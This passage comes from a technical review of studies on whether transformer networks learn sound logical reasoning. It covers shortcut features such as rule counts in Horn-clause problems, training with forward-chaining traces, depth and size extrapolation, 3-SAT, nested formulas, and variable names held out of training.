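Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT did not learn to reason, because the correct procedure is the same for every generator. The results at low depths allow the weaker conclusion that the RP-trained network learned something that works on both generators for two or three rounds. Zhang and colleagues object that it never reaches 100% even on shallow problems from its own generator. But a network could carry out a correct procedure slightly unreliably, so a score of 99.8% does not rule out that it learned one.

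### BERT could represent the correct procedure

Zhang and colleagues proved that some setting of an n-layer BERT's weights solves every problem in their format up to depth n − 2, which is depth 10 for BERT-base.

The first layer of the construction turns each rule into a vector with slots for three premises and a conclusion. Each slot holds a code for the predicate and a truth value. A dummy premise that is always true fills any empty premise slot. Facts become rules whose premises are all dummies.

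Each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. Attention lets every premise find the conclusions with the same code and copy their truth value. The copied value is between 0.8 and 1 if the predicate is proved and between 0 and 0.2 if it is not. The feed-forward network adds up the values of the three premises to get s, and gives the conclusion the new value

10 · [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

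When only B is proved in the rule "if A and B then C", the dummy and B contribute at most 1 each and A at most 0.2, so s is at most 2.2 and the formula gives 0. Once A is also proved, s is at least 2.4 and the formula gives 1, so C is proved.

Zhang and colleagues also built this network, and it solved every problem up to depth 10. Lack of capacity therefore cannot explain why trained BERTs fail at depth 6 or below. The proof does not apply directly to decoder-only models, because it relies on passing truth values from later rules back to earlier ones, which a causal mask prevents.

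### How counting rules can replace deduction

Adding a rule to a problem can make a query provable but cannot invalidate an existing proof. Problems with more rules therefore tend to have more provable queries, regardless of the rules' content.

For example, suppose the predicates are P, Q and R, the only fact is P, and the query is R. There are six possible rules with one premise, such as "if P then Q", and software picks some of them at random. If it picks one rule, the chance that R is provable is 1 in 6, because only "if P then R" proves it. If it picks two, 6 of the 15 possible pairs prove R, namely the five that contain "if P then R" and the pair "if P then Q" and "if Q then R".

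| Number of rules | Selections that prove R | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 2 | 6 of 15 | 40% |
| 3 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| 4 | 13 of 15 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 of 6 | 100% |

A program that uses only the number of rules, answering "yes" when there are three or more and "no" otherwise, gets 79% right if all five rule counts are equally common.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their RP data. The share of provable queries was 49.9% among problems with 38 rules and 92.7% among those with 80. Always answering "no" to the 6,860 problems with 38 rules and "yes" to the 2,322 with 80 would get about 61% right. The share of provable queries also rises with the number of rules in LP data, but along a different curve. A network that has learned the RP curve will therefore misjudge some LP problems.

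They call any property of a problem that correlates strongly with the label a statistical feature. The number of facts is another, for the same reason as the number of rules. So is the average number of predicates per statement, counting each fact as a statement with one predicate. Rules with more premises are harder to satisfy, so a higher average makes the query less likely to be provable.

### Removing the rule count from the data

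To test whether BERT relied on the rule count, Zhang and colleagues made a version of the RP data in which half the queries were provable at each number of rules. If a share p of a group's queries is provable, and p is above one half, balancing the group means keeping all the unprovable queries and an equal number of provable ones, which leaves a fraction 2(1 − p) of the group. Of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, only 339 would remain.

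Discarding the rest would have left few problems with many rules. They instead generated ten times as much data, 5.6 million problems, and selected from it so that each number of rules stayed as common as before. They did this only for problems with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the RP data, because going up to 110 rules would have taken more than 100 times the original data.

The network trained on the balanced data did better on LP, a generator not used in its training. At depth 6 it scored 68.1%, compared with 57.3% for the network trained on ordinary RP data. The rule count was clearly part of the problem, but a large gap remains, since the network trained on the balanced data scored 97.0% on ordinary RP problems of that depth.

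Zhang and colleagues also tested the ordinary RP network on the balanced data. At depth 6 its accuracy dropped from 95.5% to 88.3%, and they argue that only reliance on the rule count can explain the drop. This claim is slightly too strong, because the network trained on balanced data also did worse on balanced problems than on ordinary RP problems (94.4% against 97.0%). The balanced problems therefore seem to be somewhat harder, which could account for roughly a third of the drop.

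They argue that nobody can remove all such features, for two reasons. First, the list of features has no clear end, because features can be combined and some may be too complicated for anyone to think of. Second, removing several at once takes much more data, because a combination predicts the label better than any of its parts. By the formula above, balancing a group takes at least 1/(2(1 − p)) times as much data. In RP problems with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% of the queries are provable, so balancing them takes about 5.5 times the data. Restricting this group to an average of 2.65 to 2.75 predicates per statement raises the share to 97.5% and the factor to 20. With exactly 58 rules as well, the share is 99.1% and the factor is 55.6.

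This calculation assumes that the generator picks a query at random and then discards unwanted problems. Choosing the query differently avoids much of this waste. Lazić and colleagues ask about a provable predicate half the time, whatever the facts and rules are, so no property or combination of properties of the facts and rules alone can predict the label. This method fails only when every predicate is provable or when a later step, such as balancing by depth, filters the problems again. Features that involve the query, such as the number of rules that have it as their conclusion, can still predict the label.

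### Decoder-only networks with and without traces

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on decoder-only networks. They chose their queries in this way, but describe it only as a means of balancing the labels. Their paper is mainly an argument about how researchers should train AI systems to reason, and they describe the experiment in an appendix. The network had 10 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. The problems had 5 to 20 predicates, up to 40 rules and depths up to 6, and software generated new ones throughout training.

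They trained on RP problems only, once with direct answers and once with forward-chaining traces, and tested on 2,048 randomly generated problems.

| Trained on | Type of answer | Tested on RP | Tested on LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP | With a trace | 100% | 99.9% |
| RP | Direct | Much lower | Much lower |

An accuracy of 99.9% on 2,048 problems means about two errors. Even zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.15%. Traces nearly closed the gap between the generators, at least in this direction. György and colleagues did not test the reverse, training on LP and testing on RP, where BERT had done worst.

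Even on new RP problems, the direct-answer network did much worse than the one with traces, whereas BERT had scored almost perfectly on new problems from the generator it was trained on. The rule count is very unlikely to explain this, because the way queries were chosen makes it almost useless for predicting the answer. The causal mask may have made the task harder, or some of BERT's high score may have come from shortcuts that were missing here, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell. Vompa and Tammet later found that extra layers improved direct answers only when training included an additional corrective objective.

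Pan and colleagues found a similar benefit from traces on 3-SAT formulas. They trained decoder-only models of 70 and 160 million weights on traces from three generators and tested each model on all three, with the same range of variables as in training. One generator draws clauses at random, and another favours some variables and some signs. The third produces pairs of formulas that differ in a single literal, one satisfiable and the other not, so counts of any kind are nearly useless for predicting satisfiability.

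Across all combinations of training and test generator, the models answered at least 99.1% of the problems correctly, but their traces were less reliable. With 11 to 15 variables, models trained on the skewed formulas answered 99.8% of the paired ones correctly, but only 86.1% of their traces were valid from start to finish. The models therefore reached the right answer despite an invalid step in at least 13.7% of cases. Pan and colleagues contrast these results with BERT's failure, but BERT was tested on different problems and answered without writing a trace, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the traces.

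### Why high average accuracy is not enough

György and colleagues distinguish two goals. Statistical learning aims for a low average error on problems from some distribution, which in practice means problems like those in training. Exact learning, a term from Dana Angluin (1988), aims for a correct answer to every valid input. A network that achieves exact learning does well on every generator. A network that does well on every generator must also have achieved exact learning, because a generator could repeatedly produce any single problem that the network gets wrong.

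Low average error can be easy to reach even when exactness is hard. For example, suppose each input is a pair of whole numbers written in binary with m digits each, or d = 2m digits in total. One rule, h≥, outputs "yes" if the left number is at least as large as the right one. Another, h>, outputs "yes" only if the left number is strictly larger. The two rules disagree only on ties, and a randomly drawn pair is a tie with probability 2^(−m), which is 1 in 1,024 when m = 10. A learner that picks the wrong rule is then still 99.9% accurate on average, and only a tie can reveal its mistake.

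György and colleagues use symmetry to show that a particular learner will pick the wrong rule, which this example alone does not show. A learner is symmetric under a transformation g if transforming its training data changes the rule it learns in the corresponding way, that is, if A(gD) = gA(D), where D is the data and A(D) is the learned rule. An ordinary feed-forward network trained by gradient descent has no built-in bias towards particular input positions, or towards "yes" over "no" if its last layer starts out suitably random. It is therefore symmetric under exchanging the two numbers and flipping all the answers, a transformation that turns h≥ into h>.

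Their theorem says that if the inputs X come from a distribution that has the same symmetries, the learner fails to return h with probability at least 1/4 whenever the number of examples n satisfies

n < 1 / (2 · min P(h(X) ≠ gh(X))).

The minimum is taken over the transformations g, and gh is the transformed rule. The closer some transformed rule is to the correct one, the more examples the learner needs.

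For ten-digit numbers, the bound is 1,024/2 = 512 examples. (In their discussion, György and colleagues give 2^(d/2), here 1,024, twice the formula's result.) Suppose the learner sees 511 random pairs. The chance that none is a tie is (1 − 1/1,024)^511, or about 61%. Then the data are the same whether the correct rule is h≥ or h>, so the learner's output must be wrong for one of them. By symmetry it fails equally often on both, so it fails on h≥ at least 30% of the time. With 30 digits each, the bound exceeds 500 million examples.

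The bound applies to random examples, but far fewer can be enough if they are well chosen. György and colleagues prove that a maximum-margin classifier can learn any such rule from 2d + 2 suitable examples. This kind of classifier places the boundary between "yes" and "no" as far as possible from the examples on both sides. For two ten-digit numbers, 2d + 2 is 42 examples.

#### Applying the bound to Horn problems

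The theorem has little direct bearing on Horn problems. Transformers treat all tokens alike before training, so renaming predicates is one of their symmetries. But renaming every predicate consistently never changes whether a query is provable, so here gh is the same rule as h. György and colleagues state the formula for every g except the identity, but it must also exclude any g that leaves the rule unchanged. Otherwise it would require infinitely many examples even for the rule "always answer no", which a learner that always returns that rule gets right without any. Flipping all the answers does change the rule, but a single example is enough to rule out the flipped version because every answer differs. Swapping a predicate name with a word such as "then" would produce texts that the generator never produces, which violates the condition on the distribution.

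A learner cannot distinguish two procedures that agree on all its training data, and this simpler point does carry over. Whether the learner learns the correct procedure depends on its inductive bias, which the theorem does not determine for Horn problems.

György and colleagues add that the usual training objective can push a network away from a correct solution. They cite a 2023 talk by Guy Van den Broeck, who co-wrote the BERT study. He started a transformer from weights that solved a logic problem exactly, and further training on examples of that problem could stop it from solving the problem exactly. György and colleagues compare this with gradient descent on number comparison, which drifts towards the maximum-margin boundary even from a correct starting point. On random data, that boundary may misclassify some unseen inputs.

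#### Objections to exact learning as a goal

György and colleagues discuss four objections:

- **Current methods are working.** Larger models and more benchmarks may eventually produce exact reasoning, or come close enough for practical purposes. They reply that even rare errors become a safety problem when AI systems can act on their own and a mistake could be catastrophic. They also expect faster progress if researchers state the goal openly.
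- **Nobody can check exactness.** Testing a network on every pair of m-digit numbers takes 2^(2m) tests. György and colleagues agree that this is hard, but they point to formal verification and to deliberate searches for inputs that make a model fail. They also think that the goal can guide the design of training methods even where nobody can confirm success.
- **Symbolic systems already give guarantees.** In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, learning guides the search for a proof and cannot make a wrong proof pass. Their answer is that this works only when the problem is already in formal notation or easy to translate into it.
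- **A learned translator can supply the formal notation.** The translator would then have to be flawless itself. They cite a 2025 system that translated 76% of problems correctly when they resembled its training data and 46% when they did not.

The reply to the first objection is the weakest. It gives a reason to value exactness in high-stakes uses, but no reason why the present approach cannot get close enough for most others. The experiment with traces gives the objection some support, since changing the training data alone reduced errors on LP problems to about one in a thousand.

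### Whether the lower bound covers training with traces

As stated, the theorem covers only rules with a single yes-or-no output. Its proof depends on how often two rules produce the same training data, and traces can make such matches much rarer.

In number comparison, the bound depends heavily on the format of the trace. If the trace goes through the digits from the left and stops at the first difference, h≥ and h> produce the same trace for every pair except ties, so the trace doesn't help the learner. Suppose instead that it starts from the right and records the current verdict after each digit. When the last digits of the two numbers are equal, which happens in half of all pairs, the first verdict is "yes" under h≥ and "no" under h>. Replacing the tie probability of 1/1,024 in the formula with 1/2 lowers the bound from 512 examples to one.

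Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, turn this idea into a general measure. For two procedures, it is

I = −log P(same trace and same answer),

where P is the probability over random inputs. For a whole set of candidate procedures, they take the lowest value of I between the correct procedure and any candidate whose answers are wrong more often than a chosen error rate ε. The number of examples that a learner needs then grows in proportion to 1/I, compared with 1/ε for answers alone. In the right-to-left format, I for the pair h≥ and h> is 0.69, about 700 times the error rate of 1/1,024.

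Training on forward-chaining traces should likewise discourage the model from relying on the rule count. A procedure that only counts rules often gives the right answer, but it does not produce the right sequence of deductions, so it fails on almost every training example with a trace. This is consistent with the near-perfect transfer from RP to LP. However, the guarantee from Altabaa and colleagues does not predict that transfer, because it covers only test problems from the same distribution as the training problems.

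Traces do not help distinguish procedures that differ only outside the training range. If no training problem is deeper than 6, a procedure that stops after six rounds of forward chaining produces the same traces and answers on the training problems as one that continues until nothing new appears.

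## Tests on longer proofs and more variables in models trained from scratch

Only testing on problems outside the training range can show whether a network has learned to stop after six rounds of forward chaining or to continue until it can derive no new facts. Vompa and Tammet ran such tests on small networks modelled on Meta's Llama 3, with 8 layers, vectors of 256 numbers and about 2.2 million weights. They trained the networks on RP problems with 5 to 30 predicates and depths from 0 to 6, then tested them on RP, LP and LP* problems with up to 60 predicates and depths up to 12.

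The four test sets combine two ranges of depth (0 to 6 and 7 to 12) with two ranges of predicate count (5 to 30 and 5 to 60). Each set has 6,000 or 7,000 problems, half of them provable. The range from 5 to 60 includes sizes seen in training, so its scores are probably higher than they would be on only the problems with more than 30 predicates.

On problems within the range seen in training, an ordinary decoder that answered directly was right 87.9% of the time on RP but only 56.8% on LP. With traces, it scored 95.4% on RP and 81.1% on LP. György and colleagues reported 99.9% on LP with traces, but their network used vectors four times as long, and their problems had at most 20 predicates.

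### Changing the data, the mask and the objective

Vompa and Tammet made three changes to improve on these results.

#### Paired problems

The r2 heuristic pairs each training problem with another that has the opposite answer and nearly the same surface statistics. The worked example from the first section and its changed version are such a pair.

To make a provable RP problem unprovable, the software works in small steps:

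1. It removes a rule or fact, choosing the removal that leaves the deepest chains of deductions.
2. It usually adds a replacement. A removed rule gives way to a new one with the same conclusion but different premises, which do not restore the proof.
3. It repeats this, up to 100 times, until the query is unprovable.

In the opposite direction, the software replaces one rule whose conclusion is the query with a rule that completes a proof of the intended depth.

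The correlation between the number of rules and the label is 0.28 in the original RP data, −0.25 in the altered problems and 0.02 in the combined data. The correlation between the number of rules that conclude the query and the label falls only from 0.49 to 0.13. Vompa and Tammet point out that a network could learn to distinguish altered problems from original ones and apply a different shortcut to each.

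Their argument for why pairs discourage shortcuts concerns linear classifiers, which multiply each surface feature by a weight and add up the results. Let Δφ be the difference between the features of the two partners. To keep their scores at least ε apart, the weights w must satisfy

‖w‖ ≥ ε / ‖Δφ‖.

Halving the difference between the partners doubles the size of the weights needed, and training penalises large weights. A transformer is not a linear classifier, so this argument is a reason to try the method but does not prove that it works.

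Vompa and Tammet also balance the data differently from Zhang and colleagues, who count the depth of unprovable queries backwards. Most of those unprovable RP problems are shallow by the forward count, so depth is a clue to the answer. Vompa and Tammet balance by the forward count to remove this clue.

#### Two-way attention

Another change removes the causal mask inside the problem statement, so tokens there can attend in both directions. In the tables below, only the results without this two-way attention are for decoder-only models in the usual sense.

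#### Joint training

The last change, which Vompa and Tammet call the corrective objective, trains one network to give both direct answers and traces. Each training text contains a problem, then the direct answer, then the trace. The mask lets both outputs depend on the problem but not on each other. In tests, the network still produces a direct answer in one pass.

Putting the two outputs in separate training texts works almost as well for direct answers as combining them, with 85.3% against 85.7% on LP in the familiar range. The benefit therefore comes from learning both tasks, not from the combined format.

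#### Results on LP

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on LP for 8-layer networks. The number before the slash is for direct answers and the number after it is for traces.

| Changes made | Up to 30 predicates, depth 0–6 | Up to 30 predicates, depth 7–12 | Up to 60 predicates, depth 0–6 | Up to 60 predicates, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 / 81.1 | 48.2 / 64.9 | 55.3 / 71.6 | 45.2 / 53.1 |
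| Pairs | 58.2 / 94.5 | 50.6 / 84.0 | 56.6 / 86.3 | 53.8 / 61.4 |
| Two-way attention | 56.8 / 93.0 | 49.3 / 76.6 | 55.0 / 85.0 | 45.2 / 56.7 |
| Joint training | 66.3 / 90.4 | 48.5 / 73.3 | 61.4 / 79.2 | 46.0 / 54.3 |
| Pairs, two-way attention | 65.6 / 93.2 | 53.9 / 76.2 | 63.4 / 84.1 | 54.3 / 55.9 |
| Pairs, joint training | 77.7 / 94.0 | 60.5 / 83.2 | 72.4 / 83.6 | 54.9 / 62.8 |
| Two-way attention, joint training | 81.0 / 94.2 | 55.4 / 75.2 | 74.6 / 83.9 | 47.8 / 52.5 |
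| All three | 85.7 / 97.4 | 62.7 / 87.1 | 80.9 / 88.2 | 55.4 / 60.8 |

For direct answers, two-way attention has no effect on its own, but it adds almost 15 points in the familiar range when combined with joint training. For traces, an ordinary decoder trained on pairs scores within about three points of the best result in every column. The causal mask therefore hurts performance only slightly when the network writes traces and its training data contain few shortcuts.

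Some direct-answer scores are below 50%. Guessing on 6,000 balanced problems would almost never score below 48%, so the networks that scored 45% must rely on a cue that points to the wrong answer more often than the right one.

Vompa and Tammet also trained versions with feed-forward networks, which makes 16 combinations. Averaging over them gives the effect of each change in percentage points, again on LP:

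| Change | Up to 30, depth 0–6 | Up to 30, depth 7–12 | Up to 60, depth 0–6 | Up to 60, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: joint training | +18.9 | +5.3 | +15.4 | +0.6 |
| Direct: two-way attention | +8.4 | +2.8 | +7.1 | +1.0 |
| Direct: pairs, with joint training | +7.1 | +9.2 | +7.9 | +7.8 |
| Direct: pairs, without joint training | −0.6 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +7.8 |
| Direct: feed-forward networks | −2.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
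| Trace: joint training | −0.8 | −2.1 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Trace: two-way attention | +6.0 | +5.7 | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| Trace: pairs | +3.7 | +7.1 | +4.3 | +5.1 |
| Trace: feed-forward networks | −0.8 | +0.6 | +1.7 | +0.7 |

These averages can mislead without the absolute figures. In the jointly trained networks, the 7.8-point gain from pairs in the last column raises accuracy only from about 46.5% to 54.3%, or from slightly worse than guessing to slightly better. The pairs removed a misleading cue there but left the network with little ability to solve the problems.

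The figures in the first table also come from single training runs. When Vompa and Tammet trained the model with both two-way attention and joint training three times, its direct accuracy in the familiar range averaged 76.9% (standard deviation 5.8 points), compared with 81.0% in the table.

Pairs double the amount of training data, which could help by itself. To check this, the comparison was repeated over three runs with half as many original problems. Pairs still added 7.4 points to direct accuracy at depths 7 to 12 with up to 30 predicates. They added 8.2 points at depths 0 to 6, but this gain varied so much between runs that it could be due to chance.

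#### What the direct-answer networks had learned

Without joint training, pairs sharply reduced the ordinary decoder's direct accuracy on RP, the training generator, from 87.9% to 55.7%. Vompa and Tammet suggest that the network had depended on shortcuts, and that removing them left it with no usable learning signal. This would also explain why György and colleagues' network did so poorly on direct answers even for new RP problems, since their way of choosing queries had removed the most obvious shortcuts.

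Joint training provides a signal that training on answers alone lacks. In eight-layer networks with pairs and two-way attention, it raised direct accuracy on RP from 83.3% to 98.4%. The number of layers, the mask and the problems stayed the same, so a shortage of layers cannot explain the lower score.

Scores near 50% can also result from the settings for weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step. When Vompa and Tammet switched it off for the weights that rescale the vectors between operations, direct accuracy on RP fell from 98.4% to 54.2%, even with all three changes in place.

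### Greater depth compared with more variables

The LP results combine a change of generator with changes in depth and size. On RP, the generator stays the same, which gives a cleaner comparison. These are the scores of the 8-layer network with all three changes:

| RP problems | Direct answer | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 predicates, depth 0–6 | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Up to 30 predicates, depth 7–12 | 72.9% | 96.8% |
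| Up to 60 predicates, depth 0–6 | 96.9% | 95.4% |
| Up to 60 predicates, depth 7–12 | 74.9% | 75.2% |

When models answer directly, greater depth lowers their scores by about 25 points, and more predicates lower them by 1.5. Problems with more predicates also have more rules and a longer text, so the main obstacle is clearly depth and does not seem to be the number of variables or the length of the input.

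The results are different for traces, where greater depth alone lowers performance by 3 points and more predicates alone lower it by 4.5, but the two together lower it by almost 25. The most likely reason is trace length. A deeper query takes more rounds to reach, and a larger problem allows more deductions in each round, so traces may become much longer than those seen in training only when both increase. However, Vompa and Tammet did not vary trace length separately, so the pattern could also come from the larger number of rules to choose from at each step, or from positions that were rare in training.

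They also checked the traces on LP for invalid steps and missed deductions. Invalid steps were more common until training included pairs, which made the two errors about equally common. Two-way attention reduced both.

Reinforcement learning on RP problems did not improve generalisation. Vompa and Tammet rewarded correct answers, and in some versions added a bonus for each valid deduction and a penalty for each invalid one. GRPO, a standard method, barely changed accuracy on problems from the other generators. FlowRL, which is designed to keep a variety of good solutions rather than only the highest-scoring ones, made the network miss more deductions, and accuracy fell further as depth increased.

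### From 8 to 128 layers

With all three changes, adding layers brought the accuracy of direct answers close to that of traces. The table shows accuracy on LP, again with direct answers before the slash and traces after it.

| Layers | Up to 30 predicates, depth 0–6 | Up to 30 predicates, depth 7–12 | Up to 60 predicates, depth 0–6 | Up to 60 predicates, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 / 97.4 | 62.7 / 87.1 | 80.9 / 88.2 | 55.4 / 60.8 |
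| 16 | 96.6 / 98.7 | 60.3 / 83.5 | 92.2 / 92.4 | 53.7 / 61.0 |
| 32 | 99.6 / 99.8 | 72.0 / 92.3 | 97.5 / 95.4 | 59.7 / 71.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 81.8 / 98.3 | 98.5 / 97.8 | 71.9 / 81.6 |
| 128 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 93.2 / 98.3 | 98.9 / 97.0 | 78.0 / 83.0 |

Vompa and Tammet count the gap as closed once direct answers are within one percentage point of traces at every depth and stay there in all larger networks. Within the training depth, models need 48 layers to meet this standard on LP problems with up to 30 predicates, and 32 layers on those with up to 60.

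At depths 7 to 12, the gap between direct answers and traces on LP narrows to about five points by 128 layers but never closes. The one exception on RP is with up to 60 predicates, where the 128-layer network got 88.9% right with direct answers and only 81.0% with traces. This is partly because accuracy with traces had fallen from 86.2% at 48 layers.

Vompa and Tammet conclude that traces remain necessary for extrapolating to greater depths. The trend across network sizes does not show whether still larger networks would need them. It is also noisy, with one run at each size and a 96-layer network that did worse than the 64-layer one (77.8% against 81.8% on direct answers at depths 7 to 12 with up to 30 predicates).

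Other ways of enlarging the network or its training helped less. Quadrupling the number of attention heads in the 8-layer network raised direct accuracy on LP from 85.7% to 90.6% in the familiar range but left accuracy on deeper problems at 63%. Training for four times as long gave 87.2% in the familiar range and 64.6% on deeper problems. Adding layers did not help without joint training. Networks trained only on direct answers, with pairs and two-way attention, scored 65.6% with 8 layers, 53.9% with 16 and 61.6% with 32.

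Accuracy suffers when a problem needs more rounds of forward chaining than the network has layers. In four-layer networks, joint training improved direct accuracy on LP by 15 points at depth 2 but only 3 points at depth 6. A shortage of layers explains the results at greater depth much less well. If each layer performs one round, 16 layers are enough for depth 12, but the 16-layer network, trained on problems that needed at most six rounds, scored 60.3% on the deeper LP problems, slightly less than the 8-layer network.

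It is unclear why accuracy keeps rising up to 128 layers. Forward chaining needs a number of layers proportional to the proof depth, but the number the networks needed in practice seemed to grow exponentially. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge this mismatch but do not resolve it.

### How the answer forms across the layers

Vompa and Tammet also examined the hidden states, the vectors that each layer produces at each position. In the last layer, the network compares the vector with the unembeddings of "provable" and "unprovable". This comparison does not work directly in earlier layers because they encode the same information in a different orientation.

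They therefore look for the rotation or reflection R that brings the vectors H of an earlier layer as close as possible to those of the last layer, by minimising

‖HR − H_last‖.

They compute R from a sample of training problems, apply it to new problems and compare the results with the two unembeddings. This method, known as Procrustes alignment, does not train a separate classifier on the correct answers, so it is unlikely to have learned to solve the problems itself.

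In the 8-layer network with all three changes, the layer at which the right answer appears depends on how many premises the rules have. If every rule has one premise, most queries of depth δ have the right answer after about log₂ δ layers, or three layers for depth 6. If every rule has three premises, it takes about δ layers.

This pattern fits the two strategies from the theory section. A network can combine rules and double its reach with every layer when each rule has one premise, but forward chaining takes less computation when rules have several. The accuracy of smaller networks also fits. At depth 5, a four-layer network got 92% of RP problems right when all rules had one premise and 65% when all had three. An eight-layer network got 98% and 90%.

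The hidden states at other positions give further evidence of forward chaining. As the number of layers grows, they indicate more accurately which of the other predicates in the problem are provable. Combining rules would not produce this information, since merging "if A then B" and "if B then C" into "if A then C" does not establish B. But this measurement shows only that the information is present. Vompa and Tammet did not alter the hidden states to see whether the answers changed, and they think the network may mix the two strategies.

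A Universal Transformer applies a single layer eight times instead of using eight different ones, which resembles forward chaining more closely. With feed-forward networks included, its direct accuracy on LP averaged 95.9% in the familiar range, compared with 89.1% for the ordinary stack. At depths 7 to 12 with up to 30 predicates, both scored 63.4%. Repetition thus helped with a new generator but not with deeper proofs. However, the network always stopped after eight repetitions, so if each repetition performed one round of forward chaining, it could not have reached depths 9 to 12.

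### Satisfiability problems with more variables

Pan and colleagues found a similar limit in decoders that use an ordinary causal mask and write out their search for a solution to a 3-SAT formula. They trained one group of models on formulas with 6 to 10 variables and another on formulas with 11 to 15. Each training set had 500,000 formulas.

As the previous section described, switching generators hardly mattered at sizes seen in training. Pan and colleagues then tested models trained on the paired formulas on every size from 4 to 20 variables. Accuracy dropped drastically above the training range. They show this in curves but don't give percentages.

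Pan and colleagues shuffled the variable numbers so that all 20 appeared in training, which rules out unfamiliar names as the cause. The ratio of clauses to variables also stayed nearly constant, but the number of clauses, the length of the input and the length of the search all grew with the number of variables.

These lengths alone could cause the failure. A formula with p variables takes between 16.4p and 17.6p tokens, so one with 10 variables takes at most 176. The traces of the hand-built 3-SAT network stayed below about 139 tokens for 10 variables. If the training traces were about as long, a model trained on 6 to 10 variables was never trained on positions beyond about 315. A formula with 20 variables takes at least 328 tokens, so it passes that limit before the trace begins.

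The trained models' 850-token context window may add to the problem. A 20-variable formula and the hand-built network's longest trace together take up about 837 tokens, so a search with a few unnecessary steps might not finish.

Pan and colleagues take the drop as support for their theory, in which more variables require a larger network. Size is unlikely to explain the drop in their larger trained model, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, because the hand-built network solves formulas with 20 variables using 7 layers and vectors of 502 numbers. The trained model is probably large enough for 20 variables, but nothing in its training required it to use that capacity.

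They also propose that attention becomes too diffuse on longer inputs. They tested this on the hand-built network by multiplying its attention scores by a factor β. The network solved all the paired formulas when β was 17.5 or higher. At lower values it made mistakes, and it made more of them when there were more variables. Training on small formulas could similarly leave attention just sharp enough for small formulas. The experiment shows that this can happen in a hand-built network, but it did not measure attention in the trained models.

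### Nested formulas

Nesting can also make formulas harder, as in "not ((true and false) or not (true or false))". The usual way to evaluate such a formula is from the innermost brackets outwards. *Exploring depth generalization in large language models for solving recursive logic tasks* (2026) treats nesting depth as a separate challenge from text length, although the two increase together in most experiments.

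*Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, tested models trained from scratch on propositional formulas of limited depth. Large models with plenty of training data did slightly better than expected beyond that depth, but they did not learn compact solutions that would have worked perfectly. Results improved when software split each formula into its parts and had the model evaluate them one at a time. The models could evidently handle individual operations better than they could organise many levels of them. Splitting also shortens each input, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reduced depth and how much from reduced length.

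Training also fails to find suitable weights, even though they exist, on a task that involves no logic: completing a sequence of parentheses. In *Depth Extrapolation of Decoders Trained on Nested Structures*, Richard (2024) derived weights that work at any depth, but decoders trained by gradient descent did well only on sequences about as deep as those in training.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) separates depth from length by testing nested plans instead of logic problems. Every plan has 48 subgoals and 194 tokens, and its depth depends only on how the subgoals are arranged. In networks with 2 to 12 layers, the depth a network could resolve in one call depended on the depth of its training plans, not on its number of layers, so neither longer inputs nor a shortage of layers can explain the limit. The networks succeeded on deeper plans when these were split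 into several calls.

Networks that repeat the same layers have done much better on nested formulas. The model in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained on Boolean expressions of depth 1 to 8 and got over 90% right at depth 14. Its accuracy rose as it repeated its computation more often. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reports that tiny networks trained only on depths 1 and 2 made no mistakes on 100 Boolean problems at each depth from 3 to 30.

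Transformers can therefore learn a procedure that still works on problems much deeper than those in training. These successes may not carry over to Horn problems, because there the network has to search the whole text for rules that apply. The value of a nested formula depends only on the values of its parts, and the brackets show which parts belong together. The repeated layers also differ from the standard decoder design.

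*Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema, 2025) tested encoder-decoder transformers, which process the input with one network and write the output with another. The task was to find truth values that satisfy a formula with at most five variables. After training on formulas of up to 35 tokens, a transformer with standard position encodings solved 94% of new formulas within that length but only 66% of longer ones. With encodings based on each token's place in the formula's tree, accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. Unfamiliar positions probably caused a good part of the drop, because the longer formulas were no harder to satisfy by guessing and the encoding made a large difference.

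Langedijk and colleagues also removed certain combinations of operators from the training data, mostly by rewriting formulas in an equivalent form. For example, "not (a or b)" becomes "not a and not b". Networks trained without "not" in front of "or" failed even on "not (a or b)", and one output that a is true and b is false. The same happened with graph-based and recurrent encoders. Networks trained without "not b" could still handle it, because they had learned to negate the other variables. The formulas that failed were shorter than most of the training examples, so length and depth did not cause the failure. The networks seem to have learned negation separately for each operator.

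## Tests on variable names never seen in training

Renaming every variable in a Horn problem changes neither the proof steps nor the answer. New names therefore require no extra reasoning, unlike deeper proofs or more variables. Decoders that do well on familiar names can still fail when a single name is new.

### A test with 100 held-out names

Lazić and colleagues trained ten-layer decoders with 60 to 75 million weights on RP problems with up to 20 predicates, each with a forward-chaining trace. The names in each problem were single tokens drawn at random from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600, depending on the network. Each network trained for 50,000 steps of 256 new problems, or 12.8 million problems in all. The networks had vectors for the 100 held-out tokens, but those tokens never appeared in the training inputs or outputs.

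The tests used 2,048 problems in three versions: with familiar names only, with a held-out token as the query's name, and with held-out tokens for all the names.

All the networks did well on familiar names. The standard network failed both of the other versions. (The paper plots the accuracies as curves and describes them in words, without giving percentages.)

The traces show what goes wrong. One problem had the rules "if enchanting then U" and "if perfect then silly", the fact "enchanting" and the query U, where U stands for a held-out token. Applying the first rule proves U at once. The network did this instead:

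1. It copied the first rule as "if enchanting then perfect" and added "perfect" to the facts.
2. It copied the same rule again, now as "if enchanting then ugliest", and added "ugliest", a word that occurs nowhere in the problem.
3. It applied the second rule and added "silly".
4. It answered "no".

The network selected a rule whose premise was already known and added a conclusion, as forward chaining requires. But it never output the unseen variable name U, and used words from its training data instead.

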